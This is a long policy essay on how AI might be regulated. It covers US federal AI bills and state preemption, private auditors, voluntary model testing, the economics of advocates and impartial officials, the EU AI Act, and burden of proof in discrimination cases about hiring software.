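Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House Democrats' AI commission rejected it within hours, writing in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the labor, industry and civil society groups the commission had consulted agreed it was no basis for talks. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

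The draft's critics objected to different provisions. Companies would face audits, while unions and consumer advocates stood to lose state laws, so opposition from both sides does not show that the draft was balanced. A balanced draft would have given each side something of similar value, but the worker provisions were mostly notices, studies and forecasts.

By September OpenAI was urging congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to an email described in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Under George Stigler's theory, large companies would welcome rules that burden small competitors more. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit that theory well, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A simpler motive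 might be that a federal law could free companies from state ones.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that three House members are starting a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee on AI safety modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee is an awkward model for anyone worried about regulatory capture, because it became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters before Congress dissolved it in 1977. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress can regulate AI. He complains that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who vote on those laws. The company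 drafts support his first claim, though Congress has passed none of them.

### How preemption can remove protection

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It can leave a state regulator with the same mandate, staff and budget but without the rules it relied on to protect people.

The June draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, and it defines development as whatever a developer does before deployment. It would probably override a state rule requiring vendors of hiring software to check, before selling it, whether it marks applicants down for gaps in their résumés. No federal rule would replace the state's, because the draft's own safety duties cover only catastrophic risks from the largest models. The state agency could still have a statutory duty to protect job applicants, but it could no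 longer require vendors to run the check.

The draft would still let states enforce laws that apply to everybody, such as bans on discrimination, and laws on how companies use AI once it is deployed. A state could still make the employer test the software after buying it, though the employer may understand the software too poorly to run the vendor's test. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is therefore too broad, although some protections would be lost. Trahan's office told reporters that one would be a new California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner.

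There is a good argument for a single national rule. If all 50 states required their own annual audit at $200,000 each, a developer would pay $10 million a year to have the same model audited 50 times, and small companies would find this hardest to afford. A federal rule would also cover people in states that have passed no law. In an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". But that supports a federal minimum, which states could exceed. To justify banning stricter state rules, supporters have to show that the burden of differing rules outweighs the benefit of the extra protection.

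The White House argues in its framework that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting children and consumers. Congress has been reluctant to go that far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

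The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace less state law than the June draft. It would bar new state duties only on the subjects it regulates, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. That still covers the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Act would not block a state rule about bias in hiring software. LawAI, a legal research institute, had called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act moves toward both changes.

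Even preemption that matches the federal rules exactly has a drawback for the public, because states can no longer go further if the federal rules prove weak. IAPP reports that California recently enacted a law under which a state agency will designate private organizations to assess the risks of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act could prevent the state from requiring developers to use these organizations. If the federal Under Secretary then licensed lenient auditors, California could not require stricter ones.

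### Private experts under public supervision

California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act both rely on private verifiers, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and cannot update them fast enough. In their design, the government decides only what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks their results and takes away the licenses of those that fail.

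Under this division, the legislature chooses whom the law benefits and private regulators do the technical work. For example, a legislature could require hiring software to reject equally qualified applicants with and without disabilities at nearly the same rate, and private regulators would compete on how to measure and achieve that. It could also set an outcome that ignores applicants' interests. The private regulators don't need a view on whom the law should favor, but they need an incentive to report what they find.

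A company that pays its own auditor will prefer a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that auditors found only 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulates, while independent checks found 59 percent. For a random group of plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants cut their pollution. These changes made the auditors independent of the plants without requiring them to advocate for the neighbors.

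By this standard, the FRONTIER Act has some of the right safeguards. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose its license if models it had assessed turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned the developer and proposed a fix. Congress's auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence. But the largest developers would still hire their own verifiers, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A central fund and random assignment would be easy to add.

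The June draft, by contrast, would have weakened verifiers' accountability to the public by making licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The sponsors may have feared that no firm would take the work if missing one flaw could bankrupt it. People harmed by a missed flaw would have had little recourse against the verifier, so holding verifiers accountable would have depended almost entirely on the government's readiness to revoke licenses.

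Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can review its rules and decisions. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that Congress could reproduce the arrangement. The government originally meant to stay in the background, and the commission's chairman compared its power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. In 1975, after self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the commission much more control. Frazier argues that FINRA has since acquired many of the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

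An AI version would face the same problem, because its decisions could keep a company out of the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the commission reviewed the case. Frazier therefore proposes several small private bodies, each overseen by an agency that knows its subject. A body for cybersecurity testing would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies could research, test and audit, but they would leave penalties and decisions to block a model to the government, at least unless their actions received prompt public review.

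Frazier's rule about coercion makes sense whichever side a legislature wants to favor. His examples, like the bills, concern disasters, but a legislature could use the same design to attach a body of hiring-software testers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which would give the clerk's investigator the expertise to read the scoring records. A self-regulatory body can also be told to protect a weaker party. FINRA is funded by the securities industry, but American securities law requires its rules to protect investors and the public interest.

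### Does taking no side win access?

The main practical argument for a neutral technical body is that AI companies will show it things they would hide from an opponent. A company can give testers an unreleased model with the safeguards removed and tell them what worries its engineers. Testers with only the public product might miss a serious flaw. If a protective mandate made companies stop cooperating, the public could end up less safe.

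The record of voluntary testing gives this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take control of ChatGPT Agent, and said it had fixed the flaw within one business day. Anthropic gave CAISI and the British institute internal documents and early versions of its safeguards, and rebuilt part of the system after they found a way around it. Both accounts come from the companies, which had reason to publicize the successes.

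Cooperation has also been unreliable. Leading developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 that governments should test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not given the British institute early access. *Time* reported that in 2025 Google let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. A hostile regulator cannot have been the reason for the delay, because the institute had no powers and no mandate to protect anyone from Google.

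The American record does not isolate the effect of neutrality either. CAISI has had instructions to help the industry since June 2025, and it has no power to punish anyone. Companies may cooperate because it is friendly, because it can't punish them, or because they get free expert testing. The last three companies signed almost a year after Lutnick's announcement, so friendliness alone did not bring them in quickly. They signed about a month after a developer warned that its new model was much better at both exploiting and fixing software flaws, and fear of what the models could do may have mattered more than CAISI's friendliness.

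The June draft would have encouraged companies to be candid with CAISI by promising that the information they shared could not "be used by any Federal, State, local, or Tribal government to regulate" the activity it concerned. If a company told CAISI that its chatbot could easily talk elderly users out of their savings, no regulator could use that disclosure to make the company change the chatbot. CAISI's testers would learn more, but customers might be no safer unless the company chose to act.

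In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. The following year it had NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports and remove the names. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots have since sent in well over a million reports. This success supports the claim that people confide more readily in a body that cannot punish them. It also shows that such a body can work alongside a strict regulator, and that leniency can have limits.

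The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to demand a lot from AI companies without relying on anyone's goodwill. Its power over them comes from an old law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company's profit counts in that test only if it benefits consumers or competition, so the FTC already applies something close to a consumer standard.

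In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. CAISI cannot compel companies to provide documents or testimony.

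How a general consumer law is applied still depends on who enforces it. In December 2025 the same agency canceled an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could produce fake customer reviews, after the White House told it to reconsider past cases that might burden AI innovation. The statute had not changed between that decision and the subpoenas.

Subpoenas also work best for information that someone has already written down. They can produce an incident report, but they will not get an engineer to mention a weakness she has not recorded. A company that expects a lawsuit may also tell its staff to write less. Voluntary testers can find such weaknesses but cannot make the company fix them. A government that wants both kinds of information could keep the testers separate from the investigators, as in aviation, and exclude serious harm from the testers' promise of confidentiality.

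The testers would still have to be impartial between rival companies, because OpenAI will not hand over an unreleased model if it thinks Google might learn its secrets. The testers can do that and still work under a law that puts the public's safety ahead of every company's profits.

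## Advocates, committed staff and impartial judges

Suppose a neutral agency is reviewing its rules for hiring software and can tighten them, relax them or leave them alone. It first needs someone to look for proof that the software harms applicants like the accounts clerk, and for proof that the rules burden employers needlessly. The agency could ask one neutral investigator to look for both, or it could hire two advocates and give each one side. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued that the two advocates can do the job better.

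### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole developed the full argument in *Advocates* (1999), but Tirole had already worked through its simplest form in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993). In an example with invented figures, each search takes $30,000 worth of effort and has a 25 percent chance of finding proof. The agency tightens the rules if it sees only proof of harm and relaxes them if it sees only proof of needless burden. If it sees both or neither, it leaves the rules unchanged.

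If the agency could pay for proof directly, $120,000 for each piece would be enough to make one investigator search for evidence on both sides, at an expected cost of $60,000. But good evidence is hard to define in a contract before anyone has found it, so rewards often depend on the decision instead. Lawyers earn more if they win, and a minister's career may depend on what she obtained for her department.

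An advocate for applicants wins only if she finds proof and the employers' advocate does not, and the chance of that is 18.75 percent. A $160,000 bonus for winning is therefore worth $30,000 to her on average, just enough to make the search worthwhile. The agency pays two advocates an average of $60,000 in total.

A neutral investigator would earn a bonus if the rules changed in either direction. Searching one side gives her a 25 percent chance of earning it. Searching the other side too raises the chance only to 37.5 percent, because if she finds proof on both sides, it cancels out and the rules stay the same. The agency must offer a bonus of $240,000 to get her to spend another $30,000 of effort for those 12.5 percentage points, so it pays $90,000 on average.

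In general, if each search costs K and succeeds with probability x, two advocates cost 2K in expected pay. One neutral investigator costs

2K × (1 − x) / (1 − 2x)

This comes to 2.25K if x is 0.1, 3K if it is 0.25 and 6K if it is 0.4. Once x reaches 0.5, searching both sides gives the investigator no better chance of a bonus than searching one, so no bonus will induce her to search both. She will search only one, and the agency will get one-sided evidence from a formally neutral employee.

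Real investigators have other reasons to be thorough. Tirole accepted that making a good case helps their careers, because colleagues often remember it whichever way the decision went. But *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

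One drawback of advocates is that they hide evidence against their side. Suppose the applicants' advocate discovers that an expensive audit has never detected a biased system. She keeps this to herself, the employers' advocate finds nothing, and the agency leaves a useless rule in place. For this reason, Tirole expected advocates to produce too little change. A single investigator who can hide evidence may produce too much change, because if she finds proof on both sides, she can conceal one piece and collect her bonus.

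Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, divided the search into two periods. If the employers' advocate finds proof in the first, the applicants' advocate can at best keep the rules as they are. She will stop searching unless the agency also pays her for that result, and then she may collect money for doing nothing. The agency can avoid this extra expense by having the advocates take turns and basing the second one's reward on what the first one found. Many European governments prepare their budgets this way. Spending ministries make their case first, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns makes the process longer or gives each side less time to search.

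The simple model also assumes that both advocates have the same costs and the same chance of success. In a dispute over hiring software, employers already have the scoring records, while the applicants' advocate might have to send thousands of test résumés to reconstruct them. An agency that only invites both sides to argue will mostly hear from employers, a form of information capture. A legislature that wants a neutral decision therefore has reason to help the applicants' side, because the agency would get the balanced evidence the model predicts only if the law paid for their advocate and gave her access to the records.

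### When officials should be biased

An agency can also hire staff who already care about one side. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, concluded that officials should be biased, sometimes toward the people they deal with and sometimes against them. He reasons that officials such as social workers and police officers work hard because they care about the results, since their pay depends little on how well they do their jobs.

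Sympathy makes an official work harder only if her clients benefit from accurate decisions. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him will diagnose him carefully. A tax cheat benefits from a careless audit, so a tax office does better with auditors who have little sympathy for the people they audit.

Appeals complicate matters because clients have reason to contest only the mistakes that hurt them. In an earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), Prendergast compared clients to shoppers who gain from a careless cashier because they speak up when she gives them too little change but not when she gives them too much.

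The same can be true of people who complain of discrimination. Suppose a favorable ruling is worth $30,000 to an applicant who suffered discrimination and $20,000 to one who did not. More careful investigation prevents equal numbers of wrongful dismissals and wrongful rulings against employers. If nobody corrects mistakes later, preventing one of each gains applicants a net $10,000, so a sympathetic investigator has reason to be careful. But if applicants can get half of all wrongful dismissals overturned on appeal, preventing one is worth only $15,000 to them. Preventing one of each then costs applicants a net $5,000, so an investigator who dislikes them would work harder than one who sympathizes with them.

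The clerk's position is closer to the first case. She has never seen her score, so she would struggle to prove that a dismissal was wrong, while the employer has lawyers who can appeal a wrongful ruling. Prendergast similarly thought that doctors should usually favor their patients, because patients are poorly placed to spot a bad diagnosis and investigating one is expensive. On this reasoning, an agency should choose sympathetic investigators for complaints about software that applicants cannot inspect.

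That conclusion depends on the assumption in Prendergast's model that a superior can see whatever an official finds, which may not be true in practice. Under that assumption, the official's bias affects how hard she looks but not what she reports. A biased investigator who could hide a document that helped the employer would be much more dangerous.

Agencies also cannot choose their staff freely, because people decide where to apply. Prendergast found that such jobs can attract the most and least suitable people and put off those in between. A welfare office, for example, may attract some people who want to keep out undeserving claimants and others who want to get around the rules for claimants. Higher pay does not necessarily help, since it may attract people who care about neither goal.

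### Committed staff and White House review

*Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2012) explains why a president might appoint an agency head with stronger views than her own and then have someone else check the agency's rules. An agency must first find problems worth regulating, such as a harmful pollutant, and then decide how strict to be. Officials who care more about the problem will search harder, but they will also write stricter rules than the president wants.

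Suppose the head of an environmental agency values clean air 20 percent more than the president does. In the model, each opportunity to regulate is worth 44 percent more to her than to an official who shares the president's views. She makes each rule 20 percent stricter than the president would like, but this reduces its value to the president by only 4 percent. The president is better off with her if the agency finds at least 5 percent more opportunities than it would under the other official.

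If a reviewer who shares the president's views sets the strictness of each rule, the 4 percent loss disappears. Each opportunity is still worth 40 percent more to the agency head than to an official who agreed with the president, so she works almost as hard as before. The reviewer is neutral only in that he has no special attachment to the agency's mission, because he represents whatever balance the president prefers. If he and the agency head disagree too much, she may hide evidence from him, such as proof that a pollutant is less harmful than it seemed.

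Bubb and Warren illustrate the theory with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). President Nixon wanted to revive the agency in 1969 and chose Caspar Weinberger to lead it. Weinberger dismissed 18 of its top 31 staff in about six months. The next chairman replaced about a third of the lower ranks with people strongly committed to consumer protection, and enforcement increased greatly. President Carter then appointed Michael Pertschuk, who was even more committed. Pertschuk's proposal to restrict television advertising to children provoked such a backlash that Congress curtailed the agency.

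This history also shows a drawback of committed staff. A president who wants more regulation will appoint people keener on it than she is, and a successor who wants less may appoint people more hostile to it than he is. Policy then swings further than it would if staff shared the presidents' own views. Companies that must comply with the rules, and workers who rely on them, have to plan for both extremes. Bubb and Warren did not test their explanation against simpler ones, such as presidents rewarding the groups that supported them.

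The actual reviewer in Washington is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. In 2011 it stopped the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from setting a stricter limit on ozone. The office's head at the time was Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who had criticized judges for treating the market as a neutral baseline.

Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, argue that the review is itself tilted against regulation, whichever party holds the presidency. They point to four features:

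- The office asks whether a rule costs too much, but seldom whether a stricter one would do more good.
- It examines proposals to remove rules less rigorously than proposals to add them.
- It generally does not review an agency's failure to act.
- Its small staff causes delays, and it is exempt from the procedural law that binds the agencies it reviews.

Suppose a weak rule would cost $20 million and bring $40 million in benefits, and a stronger one would cost $50 million and bring $90 million. The stronger rule is better by $20 million, but a reviewer who checks only that benefits exceed costs will approve the weak one. Bagley and Revesz cite a 2003 government audit that found 17 rules that the review had significantly changed in one year, 14 of them from the EPA. It also found that reviewers' suggestions concerned costs more than anything else. This is evidence that reviewers focus on costs,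 though some of those rules may really have been too expensive.

Defenders of the review answer that an agency with a mission will always want to spend too much on it. Bubb and Warren's theory gives them some support, because presidents who follow it will deliberately appoint officials who need restraining. But the theory calls for such officials because agencies otherwise overlook problems, and a reviewer who never examines inaction does not correct that. President Trump made the bias against new rules explicit in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for every new one they proposed.

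### Giving the public a seat

Advocates can also come from outside the agency. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which gives organized representatives of the affected public or workers a formal role beside the regulator and the firm. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same power to take the firm to court. A regulator could then gain little by hiding evidence as a favor to the firm, because the group would have it too.

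A firm might also capture the group, or the group might be too zealous to accept a sensible compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to let rival organizations compete for the role, so that a group that betrayed the people it represented could lose its seat.

Workplace safety law in the Australian state of Victoria works in a similar way. Workers elect a safety representative who can issue a notice requiring the employer to fix a hazard. The employer must comply unless it asks a government inspector, who has no stake in the dispute, to review the notice.

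The best American evidence comes from electricity regulation. State commissions decide how much profit a utility may earn and what it may charge each kind of customer. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created consumer advocates to argue before these commissions. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes the typical advocate as a public office with 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. The governor appoints the head of the office in 15 states, and the attorney general does so in seven.

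These offices cannot set prices, but they have a right to all the documents that a utility files in a rate case, and they can present their own evidence and witnesses. A commission must justify its decision on the evidence, and an advocate who thinks it failed to do so can appeal to the courts.

In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 percent on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers there, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for substantially less. The state's utility commissioners did not accept the expert's figure, but they allowed 10.045 percent, slightly less than the 10.19 percent their own staff had recommended.

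To see whether this happens generally, Fremeth and colleagues studied 1,349 rate reviews of 186 utilities from 1980 to 2007. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower on average. For an average utility, that difference was worth $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 percent of operating income. Rate reviews were also 14 percentage points less likely, and the difference was larger for utilities that dominated their state's market. Utilities usually start these reviews to get higher prices, so the team thinks advocates discourage them from asking and encourage them to control their costs. Fewer reviews can also hurt customers, since prices may stay the same when a utility's costs fall.

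States that created advocates tended to have faster-rising fuel costs and narrow Democratic majorities, and these or other differences may also have lowered returns. Fremeth and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each state with itself over time. But 16 of the 33 states had an advocate before the data began, so these comparisons depend mostly on the other 17. Thirteen of those created theirs between 1980 and 1984, when interest rates were unusually high and volatile. The team controlled for interest rates and used a second statistical method, but the estimate is still less certain than one would expect from the large number of reviews.

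Whether the lower returns are a gain depends on how much weight the regulator gives to profit. If every dollar counts equally, most of the $7.9 million is a transfer from shareholders to customers rather than a gain. But some of it may be a real saving. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that when regulators raise a utility's return by one percentage point, it acquires 3 to 4 percent more capital. They estimate that excess costs to American consumers average $7 billion a year.

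Households also paid less relative to businesses in states that had an advocate, even though most advocates have a duty to represent every kind of customer. This may be because the politicians who appoint advocates need households' votes. If so, a public advocate will best serve the customers her appointer cares about.

Congress considered creating a federal office of consumer advocate during the same period. The office's lawyers would have argued for consumers before other agencies and challenged those agencies' decisions in court, but the office would have had no power to make rules or decide cases. The House narrowly passed a version in 1975, when President Ford was threatening a veto. President Carter supported the idea, but in February 1978 the House rejected it 227 to 189 after heavy lobbying by business groups.

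Opponents called the office another layer of bureaucracy and doubted that anyone could speak for all consumers, who may disagree about whether a safer car is worth a higher price. Mancur Olson's theory suggests why the states succeeded where Congress failed. A state advocate threatened only the local utilities, and voters could see their bills rising. A federal one would have threatened almost every regulated industry, while each consumer would have noticed its work only occasionally. An advocate for people affected by hiring software would therefore probably be easier to create than one for everyone affected by AI.

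### Who speaks for people under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives people outside government and industry several ways to take part, but none is equivalent to a utility advocate. The most visible is an advisory forum. The European Commission chooses its members from large and small companies, civil society and universities, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Five public and standards bodies have permanent seats, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity.

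The forum must meet at least twice a year, and it can write opinions when the Commission or the board of national governments asks for them. Neither has to follow its advice. The Act also has no provision for paying the forum's members. A large software company can easily assign an employee to the forum, but for a charity with four staff, even a few weeks of preparation would be a serious expense.

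Many governments have named their equality bodies and data protection authorities as national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, these bodies can demand the records that companies must keep on high-risk AI systems, including hiring software. If the records do not show whether a system broke the law on fundamental rights, the bodies can ask the authority that enforces the Act to arrange a technical test, and it must do so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that they request the records through that authority instead of directly from the company. Any delay to the rules for hiring software would also delay the requirement to keep these records.

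A technical test could matter more to the clerk than anything in the forum, because an equality body could use the results in her discrimination case. But national governments often underfund these bodies.

A job applicant can also complain to the national authority herself, as can anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not give her a right to a decision or set a deadline. EU data protection law is stronger, because a person who hears nothing about her complaint for three months can take the authority to court. Consumer associations can sue on behalf of groups harmed by violations of the AI Act, but a job applicant may not count as a consumer.

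Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but the Act does not require the representatives' consent. Under German law, however, employees in most workplaces with at least five staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. A works council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

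| Representative | Who pays | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| US state utility advocate | The public | Access to filings, a decision based on the evidence, an appeal |
| AI Act advisory forum | Members themselves, unless the Commission helps | Nothing |
| Fundamental-rights bodies | National governments | Access to records, a technical test |
| Person who complains under the AI Act | The person | Consideration of the complaint |
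| German works council | The employer | Agreement or arbitration |

The works council has the strongest position because it can delay the employer's plans. German law also lets it veto the criteria for selecting job applicants, even if AI drew them up, so the employer needs the council's consent to guidelines more than the council needs the employer's. But the council answers to current employees, who might be happy with software that protects them from competition, so the clerk cannot count on them.

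### Why the person who decides a case must be impartial

A legislature can pass a law that favors workers, fund an advocate for them and hire staff who care about them, but it cannot let someone who has already taken a side decide whether a particular employer broke the law.

American courts apply this limit much more strictly to cases than to rules. In 1970 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against a school that trained women to be airline hostesses. While the case was pending, the agency's chairman had criticized newspapers in a speech for printing advertisements like the school's. The court asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that he had judged the facts in advance, and told the agency to decide again without him.

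Nine years later, the same court considered whether FTC chairman Michael Pertschuk could work on a rule about advertising to children after publicly condemning such advertising. Advertisers wanted him excluded, but the court let him take part. It reasoned that making a rule is like legislating, which requires officials to have opinions, and that only proof of an "unalterably closed mind" would disqualify him. Under the two rulings, a chairman could campaign for children while writing a rule but could not judge a company he had already publicly called guilty.

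A financial interest in the verdict can also disqualify a judge. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing alcohol because the mayor who tried the case earned $12 from the guilty verdict. An official paid a bonus for every ruling in favor of workers would have the same problem. The bonuses in Tirole's model can go to advocates, but not to the person who chooses between them.

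In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the same body to investigate and decide a case. But under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, employees who investigate or prosecute a case generally may not help decide it, although the agency's heads are exempt. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to impartial treatment by EU institutions, including the AI Office, which the AI Act's own article on impartiality leaves out. These protections do not guarantee that appointees of different parties will vote alike, as the record of the American labor board shows.

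One reason for the limit is that writing a rule involves a question of values, such as whether applicants deserve more protection, while deciding a case involves a question of fact, such as whether an employer's software marked down a particular applicant. People who dislike a rule can vote for another government. But a majority cannot change the facts of a case, and an employer that loses one cannot undo the result at the next election.

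Advocates also stop being useful if the judge has already made up her mind. If she always rules for applicants, neither their advocate nor the employers' has a reason to look for evidence, because it won't change the ruling. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) found that an expert who favors a proposal can make its approval less likely. People who want a proposal approved may work harder on it if they expect tough scrutiny. An investigator who believes every complaint could likewise hurt applicants by sending weak cases to court.

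Another reason, according to psychologists, is that people accept decisions more readily if they think the process was fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their respect for the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got what they wanted. In 1993 Allan Lind and colleagues reported that people and companies in federal lawsuits were more likely to accept an arbitrator's award, instead of insisting on a trial, if they thought the arbitration hearing had been fair. An employer that trusts the process may likewise correct its software without years of appeals.

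This survey evidence cannot fully separate cause from effect, because people who already respect the authorities may be more likely to see their treatment as fair. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research and found little proof that treating people more fairly makes them more likely to obey the law.

A feeling of fairness can also mislead people. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, the experimenters set students a target for a work task. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the target was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still rated the process as fairer than those who had no say. The AI Act's advisory forum could mislead groups that speak there in the same way, because nobody has to answer them. By contrast, state utility commissions have to respond to an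 advocate's evidence, since a court may overturn a decision that ignores it.

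## Who has to prove what

An impartial judge may hear all the evidence and still not know who is right. The side with the burden of proof then loses, so a legislature can protect workers by placing that burden on the other side, even if the regulator is otherwise neutral.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an investigator has heard everything that the accounts clerk and the employer have to offer, and she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the software discriminated. She could be wrong whichever way she rules. Write *p* for the probability that the worker is right, F for the cost of wrongly ruling against the firm, and W for the cost of wrongly ruling against the worker. Ruling for the firm has an expected cost of p × W, and ruling for the worker has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. She should therefore find for the worker if

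p × W > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + W)

The law professor John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in 1968. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the usual standard in American civil cases, and the clerk loses. If the legislature gives the worker's loss three times the weight of the firm's, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25, and she wins on the same evidence. A regulator with a profit weight of one-third would reach the same result, because it would count each dollar the firm lost as a third of a dollar lost by the worker. Criminal courts set a higher threshold. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the prosecutor must show a 90 percent probability of guilt.

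A lower threshold can mean more mistakes. If the investigator has 100 complaints like the clerk's, each with a 40 percent chance of being valid, she dismisses them all at a threshold of 0.5, and about 40 workers lose cases they should have won. At a threshold of 0.25 she upholds them all, and about 60 employers are held liable for something they did not do. The lower threshold is better only if a mistake against a worker is more than one and a half times as bad as a mistake against an employer.

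The formula also assumes a fixed set of complaints. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, argued in 2012 that the threshold of proof should depend on how people behave before any dispute starts. A low threshold discourages discrimination, but it may also discourage employers from using lawful software that looks suspicious to outsiders.

### Who holds the evidence

Another argument for putting the burden on the firm holds even if both mistakes are equally harmful. The employer might be able to export its scoring records for $2,000, while the clerk would have to spend $60,000 on test résumés to reconstruct them. If she has to prove her case, she will probably drop it. If the employer has to prove its case, it will produce any records that clear it, so a refusal suggests that the records look bad. Putting the burden on the employer therefore makes the regulator's decisions more accurate,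 which a neutral regulator should want as much as a protective one.

An Italian court used this reasoning against the delivery company Deliveroo in 2020. Unions complained that its software gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Under Italian discrimination law, the unions only had to present facts that suggested discrimination. Deliveroo then had to disprove it, and lost because it did not show how the software calculated its rankings.

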